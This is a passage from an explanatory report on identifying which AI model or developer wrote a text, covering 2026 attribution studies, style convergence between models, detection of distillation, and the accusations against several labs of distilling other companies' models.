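More capable models follow instructions better, so a user might hide a text's source by telling the model to change its style. Just giving several models the same role doesn't hide which one wrote a text. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large analysed political statements under the same instructions, with the models' names removed. A small classifier trained to identify the source had an F-score of 0.978 on analyses of 24 new statements, with texts by Qwen and Llama grouped as a fifth class. One giveaway was GPT-5.2's habit of calling claims "not verifiable as stated".

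Dietrich also asked models directly for a text's source, this time giving them a list of the four candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right one 70% of the time without examples and 99.6% of the time with forty labelled examples in its prompt. Llama 3.3 reached only 39% with examples. Any attempt to disguise a text's source therefore has to work against attributors that are also improving.

Imitating a particular person is a harder test. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, to write like 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles. They used two prompts, a simple one and one that described the features to copy. They measured the distance between texts with an encoder trained on human authors. On average, two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart and two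 by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation counted as successful if its distance from the imitated reviewer's writing was below 0.26.

Gemini 3 Pro seemed to imitate the human authors best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the writing samples far more than human authors repeat themselves. The other models' texts mostly clustered apart from those of the people they were meant to imitate. Classifiers could still separate the six models from one another and from humans.

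These models mostly failed both to sound like a given reviewer and to stop sounding like themselves. Earlier work had similar results. GPT-4o could not get past authorship verification in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), and *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models given samples of ordinary people's writing had the most difficulty imitating informal styles. The large advance from GPT-4o to the models of early 2026 clearly did not solve the problem. The table of edits suggests that this is because a prompt can specify short sentences or no bullet points but cannot list thousands of slight preferences among words, which the model may be unable to detect in its own writing.

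A determined person could also do more than prompt a model. Gupta and Ishihara cite Alperin and colleagues (2025), whose more elaborate attacks with open models fooled verification systems in up to 78% of attempts to impersonate an author and 92% of attempts to hide one. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that deliberate rewriting can also make classifiers attribute one model's text to a chosen wrong model. A fingerprint that survives ordinary editing is therefore still not proof of where a text came from.

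## Can the most capable models of 2026 be told apart?

Most of the generators in the experiments so far were older or smaller than the models people now use. In November 2026 Desai and colleagues tested 34 generators from eleven developers, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They collected up to 25 short stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces from each, for a total of 2,542 texts. For the news articles, the generators received only the topic and length of a real article from October 2026. Five frontier models then tried to name the source of each text without a list of candidates. The median story had about 2,000 words and the median article or opinion piece 900 to 1,000, so these five models had far more text to work with than a social media post would provide.

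### Three companies and the other eight

The table shows the share of texts that each attributor matched to the right source. The third and fourth columns split the developer score by who made the generator.

| Attributor | Developer, all texts | Developer, for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google texts | Developer, for the other eight companies | Family | Exact version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 99.8% | 35.1% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
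| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 97.5% | 12.0% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 58.8% | 0.2% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 28.7% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5.2 made two mistakes on the 973 texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, both on texts of about 520 words by Claude Opus 5.5. Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for nearly everything. DeepSeek scored 11.1%, less than the 14.8% it would have scored by always answering "Alibaba", which had the most texts in the collection.

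The high scores do not come from models recognising their own company's writing. Opus 5.5 and Argon both did worst on texts from their own companies. Opus 5.5 named the developer of 95.7% of Anthropic's texts, compared with 97.7% of OpenAI's and 99.7% of Google's. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never named DeepSeek as the developer of a DeepSeek text.

Changing the language made little difference either. Desai and colleagues had the same generators write opinion pieces in Bulgarian, French, Hindi, Japanese, Polish, Russian and Spanish. Opus 5.5 identified the right developer for 98.2% of the pieces from the three large companies' models, compared with 99.1% in English. The classifiers of La Cava and colleagues lost much of their accuracy on languages missing from their training data, but a frontier model has been trained on text in all seven of these languages.

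Fable 5.2 recognised 99.8% of the three companies' texts, but this figure does not measure how often its answers were right. It was right 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% of the time when it answered "OpenAI", because it also attributed many texts by the other eight to those two companies. It was right more often, 79% of the time, when it named one of the eight.

These percentages depend on the mix of texts. The eight smaller companies supplied 62% of the collection, and Fable 5.2 attributed about 18% of their texts to Anthropic. If Anthropic instead wrote 30 of every 100 texts in circulation and the eight companies together wrote 10, Fable 5.2 would answer "Anthropic" correctly about 30 times and wrongly about twice, so 94% of its "Anthropic" answers would be right.

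The attributors also saw the texts unedited, with their original typography. Fable 5.2 identified one story by Gemini 3 Flash mainly from its mixture of curly and straight apostrophes, and wrote that the story's stylistic habits alone "could fit several models". Pasting the story into a program that standardises quotation marks would remove that clue. The scores are therefore an upper estimate for edited text.

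### Why the attributors almost never name a 2026 version

The exact-version scores depend heavily on how long a model has been available. Fable 5.2 correctly named the version for 64% of the texts from the three generators released before mid-2025. The overall score implies that it got about a quarter right for the seven generators from the second half of 2025. For the 24 released in 2026, it got one text right out of 1,792. Opus 5.5 followed the same pattern and got about half right for the oldest three generators and none for the 2026 models.

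The simplest reason is that the right answer may be missing from the attributor's training data. Fable 5.2's training data run to June 2026, and fifteen of the 24 models came out after that. But the other nine came out between January and the start of June, and Fable 5.2 also named at most one of their texts correctly. To connect a style with a version number, a model needs more than a mention of that version in its training data. It needs text labelled with that number or descriptions of how that version writes, which build up only as people use the version and post the results.

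When the attributors got the version wrong, they usually named an older model from the same company. New versions evidently keep enough of the company's style to identify the developer. The versions may still differ in style despite the low scores. With samples from both, the classifier of Modarres and colleagues separated GPT-4.1 from GPT-4.1 mini 79% of the time. A similar test on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol would show whether the newest versions are as distinct.

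The attributors' confidence scores reflected this weakness to different degrees. The prompt asked for confidence in the whole answer, including the version. Fable 5.2 gave less than 50% for 771 of the 973 texts from the three large companies, though it named the right developer for nearly all of them. Argon gave 85% or more for 875 of the 972 it answered. It named the exact version correctly for only about 180 texts in the entire collection, so its confidence was far too high if its scores were for the whole answer, as the prompt asked.

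### The generator's capability or the attributor's exposure?

The results for individual generators don't fit the idea that more capable models are harder to attribute. If that were true, the newest and strongest generators should have the lowest scores. The percentages below are for naming the developer.

| Generator | Company | Released | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 87% | 61% |
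| Gemma 3 27B | Google | March 2025 | 100% | 100% |
| Command A | Cohere | March 2025 | 21% | 13% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | December 2025 | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Alibaba | April 2026 | 89% | 68% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | August 2026 | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | September 2026 | 97% | 84% |

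GPT-6 Astra is among the most capable models in the collection, and Fable 5.2 attributed all of Astra's texts to OpenAI. Command A is one of the oldest, and its developer was hard to identify. Gemma 3 came out the day before Command A, but the three best attributors recognised Google as its developer every time. Age and ability cannot explain the 79-point gap between Gemma 3 and Command A.

Release date does matter for the smaller companies. Fable 5.2 named the developer for an average of 51% of texts by the fourteen generators that they released by the start of June 2026, and for 3% of texts by the seven that came later. The later models are also more capable than their predecessors, but capability probably doesn't explain the drop, because Fable 5.2 named the developer for more than 99% of texts by the eight generators that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released after the same date. The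 difference more likely comes from how well the attributor knew each company's writing and whether the new models still wrote that way. The attributors gave most texts by Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the Qwen3.8 models to Anthropic or OpenAI, which suggests that some companies' styles had changed.

Nobody outside the laboratories can measure how much of each model's writing went into Fable 5.2's training data. Desai and colleagues note that the ranking fits market share figures from Pangram, the company behind the detector. Their parallel test on human authors provides better evidence, because the amount of each person's writing in the training data is easier to estimate. Fable 5.2 named the Reddit user behind a comment 2% of the time when the user had posted nothing in that forum in the past year. This rose to 13% for users with 1 to 50 posts and 69% for those with more than 500. The attributor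 was the same throughout, and posting more often had surely not made these people more capable writers.

More reasoning can partly make up for having seen little of an author's writing. Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit accounts it rated as only a little familiar rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. It ran at medium effort in the test on machine-written text, so a higher setting might have helped with lesser-known models, although the Reddit results do not show that it would.

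One set of results does seem to show that more capable models are harder to attribute. GPT-6.1 Sol recognised OpenAI as the source of 96% of texts by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 68% of those by GPT-6 Astra and 71% of its own. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 45% on GPT-5.4 to 17% on Astra, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 100% to 96%. However, Fable 5.2 and Argon scored 100% on all four of these OpenAI models, so the newer texts still contained enough evidence to identify the company, and the weaker attributors missed it. Anthropic's models show no similar trend. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did about equally well on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February, and Claude Opus 5.5, from September, and did best on a model released between them.

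### Attributors improve too

Desai and colleagues have much more data on how attributors improve at detection than on how they improve at naming a source. They gave 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, a sample of 860 documents and asked whether a person or a machine had supplied the ideas and which had written the prose. A model had to get both answers right to be scored correct, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

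GPT-4o, from August 2024, scored 27%, barely better than flipping coins. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 59%, and Fable 5.2 scored 91%. The three scored 55%, 75% and 94% on prose alone. Across the 61 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation between capability and getting both answers right was 0.94, so a linear fit to the capability scores would account for 88% of the variation in accuracy.

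Capability may not be the direct cause. Models with higher index scores are mostly newer, and newer models were trained on more machine-written text. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that machines wrote 31% of the text in a filtered sample of the web from August 2026. Training on such data gives a model a lot of machine prose to learn from, regardless of its skill at mathematics or programming.

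Skill at detection also does not guarantee skill at attribution. GPT-6.1 Sol got both answers right slightly more often than Opus 5.5 (84% against 81%), but it named the right developer less than half as often.

Still, Anthropic's models have been getting better at attribution quickly. Opus 5.5 was released on 22 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Given the same texts, Opus 5.5 attributed 51% of those written by Kimi K2.5 to the right developer, and Fable 5.2 attributed 93%. For Kimi K2.6, the share rose from 29% to 77%. Someone who used only Opus 5.5 might have concluded that Kimi K2.6 had hardly any fingerprint. The gain could come from better general ability, newer training data or both, but two models are too few to tell.

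### The evidence that models write alike

These results are surprising because several recent studies report that models are becoming more alike. Desai and colleagues expected this convergence to make attribution much harder. They cite Russell and colleagues (2026), who found that stories by different models converge on a shared narrative space, and Clark and colleagues (2026), who found that frontier models from different companies share a dense style that people find hard to read.

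Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, measured how much models converge in what they argue. They took 195 *New York Times* debates, in each of which invited writers had answered one question, and put those questions to GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax models. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped. On 100 pairs, its judgments of overlap matched those of each of two human annotators 93% of the time.

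Debates with more writers have more chances for a match, so the researchers compared groups at the same size. For a group of N arguments, they calculated the expected share that would have no match in a random sample of m:

U = (1/N) Σᵢ C(N − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) ÷ C(N − 1, m − 1)

Here dᵢ is the number of other arguments in the group that overlap with argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if two of nine writers make the same point, each has one match (dᵢ = 1). In a sample of five that includes one of them, the other is absent with probability C(7, 4)/C(8, 4) = 35/70, so the argument looks unique half the time.

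By this measure, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models advised people to keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar, while others wrote about religious purification or the history of advertising.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because Kim and colleagues used every human writer's own argument and only one representative argument per model, which leaves out the model's less typical answers. But the models also agreed on supporting points. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

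The 3.4% means that the main argument is almost useless for attribution. If all five models would make the same argument, it does not help to tell them apart.

The models agreed closely by default, but they responded very differently to a request for variety. When Kim and colleagues asked each one for a varied set of essays, 45% of GPT's main arguments were unique, compared with 58% of Claude's and 82% of Gemini's.

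In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) claimed more broadly that answers to open-ended prompts are uniform. One of their main examples was the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", whose answers they described as falling into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed these answers in several ways and did not find two clusters.

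They also objected to the baseline. The original study compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with that of answers to unrelated prompts. But two answers about time will be more alike than an answer about time and one about cooking, whoever writes them. With a stricter baseline, much of the apparent uniformity disappeared, though some remained. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

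Their objection is also relevant to attribution. Modarres and colleagues improved their classifier by subtracting the average answer to each prompt. A similarity score that includes this shared part can be high even when the remaining differences make the model easy to identify.

The result can also depend on what researchers compare the models with. *SlopBench* (2026), a test of repetitive machine writing, found every model more diverse than its human reference text. It also describes a study by Gude and colleagues, which found that models trained to follow instructions had less varied vocabulary and grammar than the previous generation. Both findings can be true, but neither measures how much one company's models differ from another's.

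*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) links convergence to capability most directly. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. If they picked at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often, so models' mistakes seem to become more alike as they improve. But models from the same developer, or built on the same base architecture, also agreed more often, so shared errors still contain some information about where a model came from.

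### How models can converge and stay identifiable

Models may converge in some respects and differ in others. This is clearest in opinion pieces. Kim and colleagues found little variety in the models' arguments, but Opus 5.5 identified the three large companies 99.1% of the time in much the same kind of writing. An attributor can use features of the text other than its argument.

News articles show more such differences. According to the attributors' explanations, GPT points out gaps in the evidence and leaves them unfilled, Gemini invents named sources and quotations, and Claude attributes polished remarks to people identified only by their role. The three could be easy to tell apart even if they chose the same angle on a story. The test probably exaggerates these differences, since the generators had to write news without being given any facts.

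Another possibility is that each model has become more consistent. How easily two sources can be told apart depends on the gap between them relative to the variation within each. Suppose that some feature of a text, such as its average sentence length, follows a normal distribution for each of two models. If their averages are a distance g apart and each has a standard deviation of s, the best rule puts the boundary halfway between the averages and makes a mistake with probability

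error = Φ(−g/2s)

The table compares two invented pairs of models.

| | Earlier pair | Later pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the averages | 1 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation within each model | 1 | 0.2 |
| Average squared difference between texts from different models | 3 | 0.33 |
| Average squared difference between texts from the same model | 2 | 0.08 |
| Texts attributed to the wrong model | 31% | 11% |

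The later models are much easier to tell apart, even though they are more alike by any ordinary measure. Their averages are half as far apart, and the average squared difference between their texts is a ninth of what it was, so a study of homogeneity would rightly report strong convergence. They are easier to tell apart because the variation within each model has shrunk even more than the gap between their averages. The error would have stayed at 31% if the standard deviation had only halved, to 0.5, and would have risen to 40% if it had not changed.

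Some evidence supports this explanation. Gude and colleagues' finding suggests that instruction training reduces variation. La Cava and Tagarelli found that accuracy dropped at higher temperatures, which also shows how much attribution can depend on variation within a model. But none of these studies measured both the gap and the variation over several generations of the same models, so it is unclear how much narrowing contributes to the results for the frontier models of 2026.

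Models may share habits but have them to different degrees. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) examined 13 models, from one with 410 million parameters to commercial systems, and found that they overuse the same features, including numbered lists and phrases like "in conclusion". Across the features it tracked, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 7.8 times the reference frequency and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 13.3 times. Overuse correlated only weakly with model size (0.21), but 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate negative correlation or a fairly strong positive one.

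*Voice Under Revision* (2026) found the same pattern when three models revised 300 personal narratives. All three moved the text in the same direction on each of 13 markers, towards a more varied vocabulary, fewer contractions and less use of the first person. The average shift was 0.60 standard deviations for GPT-5.4 and 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The difference between those averages is 0.69. By the formula above, an attributor using a single marker with that gap would pick the wrong model 37% of the time. If all 13 markers had the same gap and varied independently, the combined gap would be 0.69 × √13, or about 2.5, and the error would fall to 11%. Real markers are correlated, so the true error would probably be higher, but an attributor can also use far more than 13.

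## What happens when a model is new or was trained on another model's outputs?

Fable 5.2 correctly attributed most texts by Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6 to their developer, Moonshot, but none by their successor, Kimi K3. K3 came out after Fable 5.2's training data ended, so that data included none of K3's writing. Moonshot may also have trained K3 on Claude's outputs, which would make K3 write like Claude. More data on K3 would fill the gap in the training data, but it might not be enough to tell K3's writing from Claude's.

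### An old attributor meets new versions

Ko and colleagues built MAABench, a collection of texts from four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, to measure version shift. They trained attributors only on the oldest version in each family: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small from January 2025 and Llama 3 70B. They then tested whether the attributors could identify the family behind texts by the other three versions, which for Gemini were 3, 3.5 and 3.6 Flash.

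Ko and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, which took a headline, a product name or a similar detail from a human text and asked for 90 to 220 words of plain prose about it. The training texts were news articles, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews. Patent abstracts and Stack Exchange questions appeared only in the tests, and for these a different prompt told the model to write as a patent specialist or a forum member. ATLAS adapts one language model separately for each family and compares how probable a text is under each adaptation. The table shows its accuracy and that of the best of nine other methods. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

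| Test texts | ATLAS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Known versions, known domains | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Known versions, new domains | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| New versions, known domains | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| New versions, new domains | 74.3% | 65.3% |

ATLAS's score falls by less than 2 points when only the domain is new and by 15 when only the model version is new. When both are new, it falls by 25, well over the sum of the two. One possible reason is that a patent abstract shows fewer of the patterns ATLAS has learned for a model family, which leaves few to identify the family by if a new version has dropped some of them.

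A new release also seems to change a model's writing much more than changing its size does. On La Cava and Tagarelli's news articles, ATLAS was 99.8% accurate with the original seven small models and 99.7% after two were replaced with versions of about 70 billion parameters. After training on the news articles, it also attributed 95.7% of essays correctly, compared with 62.2% for the best other method.

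On MAABench, accuracy fell with each later version, both for ATLAS and for OTBDetector, the only other method for which Ko and colleagues reported results by version. The experiment cannot show whether accuracy fell because the later versions were more capable or because they were further from the training data. Training on the newest versions and testing on the older ones would help, because a similar decline in that direction could not be due to rising capability. The test is also harsher than normal practice, because an investigator would train on every version available, which would help the method learn which traits last from one release to the next.

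ATLAS mostly erred by attributing other families' texts to Claude. It attributed 32.5% of the new Gemini texts and 13.7% of the new GPT texts to Claude, while correctly identifying more than 92% of Claude's own. Each family supplied the same number of texts, so at most 68% of the texts attributed to Claude were actually Claude's. In the new domains, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of the Gemini texts and 24.2% of the GPT texts to Claude, and at most 57% of its attributions to Claude were correct.

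The choice of training versions may partly explain this. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was the newest of the five, and the others date from 2024 and 2025. If models from different companies are changing in similar ways, some of what ATLAS learned as Claude's style may be common to 2026 models in general. Claude's four versions also came out within about half a year, a shorter span than for any other family, so Claude had less time to change.

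Text from the new versions was still easy to recognise as machine-written, even when its model family was no longer easy to identify. ATLAS separated human from machine text almost perfectly on both the old and the new versions, and its AUROC was still 0.998 when the domains changed too. But this result depends on training with MAABench's own texts. Binoculars, which had no such training, had an AUROC of only 0.71 on the old versions and 0.63 on the new ones.

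### Unfamiliar or indistinguishable

An old attributor can fail because new versions of the models no longer match what it learned, or because they have become too similar for anyone to tell apart. In a hypothetical example, an attributor tells models A and B apart by average sentence length. For each model, this average varies between texts with a standard deviation of two words. The old versions of A and B average 14 and 20 words, so the attributor puts its boundary at 17.

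| | Old versions | New versions that both moved | New versions that converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length of A and B | 14 and 20 | 18 and 24 | 18 and 19 |
| Errors with the old boundary | 7% | 35% | 43% |
| Errors after retraining | 7% | 7% | 40% |

With the old boundary, the attributor attributes 69% of A's texts to B in both sets of new versions, just as ATLAS attributed many of Gemini's texts to Claude. Retraining moves the boundary to 21 words where both models moved, which returns the errors to their old level, but it barely reduces the errors where the models converged.

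Ko and colleagues did not retrain their attributors on the new versions, so the evidence on which of these happened is indirect. Some of it comes from the frontier models in the previous section. Two of MAABench's new versions, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, also generated texts for Desai and colleagues, and Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 named the right company for every one of those texts. Both models therefore still had a recognisable fingerprint, and at least part of ATLAS's difficulty was unfamiliarity. However, those texts were several times as long as MAABench's, so the result does not prove that 200 words contain enough evidence.

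More training text from old model versions is much less useful for recognizing new versions than text from the new versions themselves. When Ko and colleagues raised the training set from 1,000 texts per family to about 30,000, ATLAS's accuracy on new versions rose only from 80.1% to 84.4%. Increasing the size of the underlying language model from half a billion to seven billion parameters helped about as much, raising accuracy from 78.3% to 82.8%. On the versions that produced the training texts, 1,000 texts per family were enough for 98.7% accuracy.

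This last figure is the best available estimate of how much new data retraining requires. A thousand MAABench texts come to at most 200,000 words, which anyone with access to the new model could easily generate. The estimate assumes that the new versions differ from each other as much as the old ones did. A strong attributor may need far fewer examples, since forty were enough for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Dietrich's experiment.

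Knowing when to retrain is harder. An investigator has to learn that a new version exists and get access to it before its texts appear as evidence. They can do neither if a company uses the model only internally or an attacker has modified it in private.

### How a student picks up its teacher's style

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, on the answers. Training raises the probability the student assigns to each word of those answers, so the student learns the teacher's phrasing as well as the content of its answers. This is why Sun and colleagues could barely tell two different base models apart after training both on the same ChatGPT dialogues.

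Ko and colleagues tested whether ATLAS could identify a student model's teacher. They trained it only on GPT, Claude and Gemini, then collected 1,997 texts from each of six public models whose makers name the teacher.

They also changed the scoring, because the adaptation for one family may raise the probability of almost any machine-written text. For each text they calculated the gain gₖ, which is the average log-likelihood per token under family k's adaptation minus the average under the unadapted language model. They then compared this gain with what is normal for unrelated models:

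zₖ = (gₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

Here μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the same gain over 3,994 texts by Mistral and Llama. ATLAS attributes a text to the family with the highest zₖ. Suppose that on those texts the gain from Claude's adaptation averages 0.10 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the gain from GPT's averages 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If a new text has a gain of 0.12 with Claude's adaptation and 0.10 with GPT's, ATLAS attributes it to GPT, because GPT's gain is three standard deviations above its mean and Claude's is only 0.4 above.

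| Student's base model | Stated teacher | Texts attributed to the teacher's family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | GPT-5.2 | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5 | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Claude Opus | 76.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.3% |

ATLAS ranked the true teacher's family first for all six students. With three candidates, random guessing would achieve that once in 729 attempts. The two students built on Qwen3 8B are the most informative because they had different teachers. ATLAS attributed 94% of one student's texts to GPT and 63% of the other's to Gemini, so its attributions reflected the later training and not just the base model.

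The test was easy in two respects. The true teacher was always one of the three candidates. In at least four of the six cases, it was also the same version ATLAS had trained on, so the accuracy is weak evidence that ATLAS could identify a teacher released later.

### Recent models that write like Claude or GPT

Ko and colleagues then applied the same method to recent models with no stated teacher.

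| Model | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 31.5% | 63.6% | 4.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.2% | 84.7% | 0.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 Turbo | 6.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 56.4% | 43.6% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.5% | 27.8% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.6% | 9.3% | 0.1% |

These figures show which of three families a model resembles most, but not how closely. ATLAS matched Kimi K2.6 to Claude 85% of the time, while Fable 5.2, which could give any answer, named Moonshot for most of K2.6's texts. The results are compatible, because K2.6 can be closer to Claude than to GPT or Gemini and still have its own style.

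To check for models that resemble none of the three families, Ko and colleagues measured the share of texts on which no family's adaptation did better than the unadapted model. This share was at most 0.4% for the models in the table and between 0.6% and 30.2% for the six known students. It was 68.2% for Falcon3 7B and 74.6% for Granite 3.0 8B, neither of which is reported to be distilled from these families.

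A low share may reflect newer writing rather than distillation, since the contrast is with Falcon3 and Granite 3.0, two small models from late 2024. The share was also below 2% for five other recent models (xAI's Grok 4.7 and four from South Korean companies), all of which ATLAS matched most often to GPT. ATLAS also attributed a third of the texts from new Gemini versions to Claude, although with different scoring, so it could wrongly match a model to Claude that was never trained on Claude's outputs.

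Desai and colleagues provide stronger evidence about Kimi K3, because their attributors could name its real developer. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Fable 5.2 had recognised K2.5 and K2.6, so it should have recognised K3 too if Moonshot's style had stayed the same, even without having seen K3. The evidence about GLM-5.3 is weaker, because Fable 5.2 never attributed more than 26% of any earlier GLM model's texts to Zhipu.

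The attributors' explanations also suggest that the Kimi and GLM models' writing style changed. All three attributors noted the same dry wit in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as in Claude. Opus 5.5 also cited endings that return to the opening, and Argon cited spaced dashes and asides in brackets. They found these traits much less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. Alibaba's models changed in another direction. Fable 5.2 named Alibaba for at least 80% of the texts by each of three earlier Qwen models, but attributed most texts by the two Qwen3.8 models to GPT.

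Attributors may fall back on famous names when they do not recognise a text, so Desai and colleagues checked these results with Burrows' Delta, a standard measure in stylometry. They counted the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. They converted each count to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the average for that genre, and averaged the z-scores for each model. The distance between two models is the average difference over all 166 features:

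Δ(A, B) = (1/166) Σ |z_A − z_B|

Random halves of a single model's texts were about 0.2 apart. The newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models, except Qwen3.8 27B, were 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest model by one of the three large companies. Earlier models from the same four companies were at least 0.27 away. The newest models are probably not quite this close to a match, because averaging over half as many texts adds noise, which inflates the 0.2.

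The closer a model was to Claude relative to GPT on this measure, the more of its texts the frontier models attributed to Claude (rank correlation 0.85). They were therefore responding largely to style. Desai and colleagues also controlled for the dense writing that Clark and colleagues found in recent models from several companies. Dense writing explained only part of the shift towards Claude and GPT.

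### The accusations

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models without permission. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese laboratories and Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and later added Zhipu and Alibaba. In April the White House made a similar accusation in a memo by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the memo's main charge was that mostly China-based actors used proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models.

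In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns against US AI companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI). In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the agencies call distillation a legitimate technique in itself, but object to the scale of the campaigns and to the use of resellers to get around regional restrictions and terms of use. They also claim that distillation forms the core of these companies' development work and that the Chinese government probably knew. China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

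The accusations about Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 fit the texts closely. The advisory says that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train K3. Desai and colleagues report that Anthropic dates a campaign by Moonshot to between May and July 2026, and K3 came out in July. Anthropic also describes a 17-day campaign by Zhipu against Claude Opus 4.8 in June and July, shortly before GLM-5.3 came out in August. These accusations concern accounts and queries, which are a separate kind of evidence from writing style, so the agreement between the two gives each some support.

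The reported distillation matches the attribution results less closely for other companies. Anthropic reported more exchanges from Alibaba than from anyone else, and said that Alibaba used them for Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.7. Yet Fable 5.2 still attributed most texts by Qwen3.6 27B to Alibaba, and the Qwen3.8 models read more like GPT than like Claude. According to the advisory, Alibaba also distilled GPT-5. MiniMax M3 also reads like GPT to the attributors. Desai and colleagues link this resemblance to the advisory, but its paragraph on MiniMax lists Claude and Gemini models and no GPT model.

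Some of the advisory's details cannot be right as written. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. The error does not refute the broader charge, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory to identify exactly which model was trained on which.

The only admission from a developer came from xAI, an American company, when Elon Musk testified in court that it had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. ATLAS matched 92% of Grok 4.7's texts to GPT, and the frontier attributors also credited most of them to OpenAI.

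### What a resemblance can prove

A model can write like Claude even if its developer never queried Claude. Any model that trains on recent web pages will pick up some habits from the machine-written text in them. A developer might also train on the outputs of a third model that had learned from Claude. Or two companies might independently reward the same qualities in post-training and end up with similar prose. A distance such as Burrows' Delta is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model learned from the other, although release dates often can. Style also cannot show whether the developer had permission to train on the other model's outputs.

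A model's resemblance to its supposed teacher is weaker evidence of distillation if many models that did not learn from that teacher also resemble it. In an invented example, if 90% of models distilled from Claude read most like Claude, and so do 40% of other recent models, observing the resemblance multiplies the odds of distillation by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. This raises a 50% probability to 69%. If a sudden change from a recognisable house style to Claude's happens in 60% of distilled models and 5% of others, observing that change multiplies the odds by 12 and raises a 50% probability to 92%. This is why the change between Kimi K2.6 and K3 is better evidence of distillation than the finding that K2.6 most resembled Claude out of three options.

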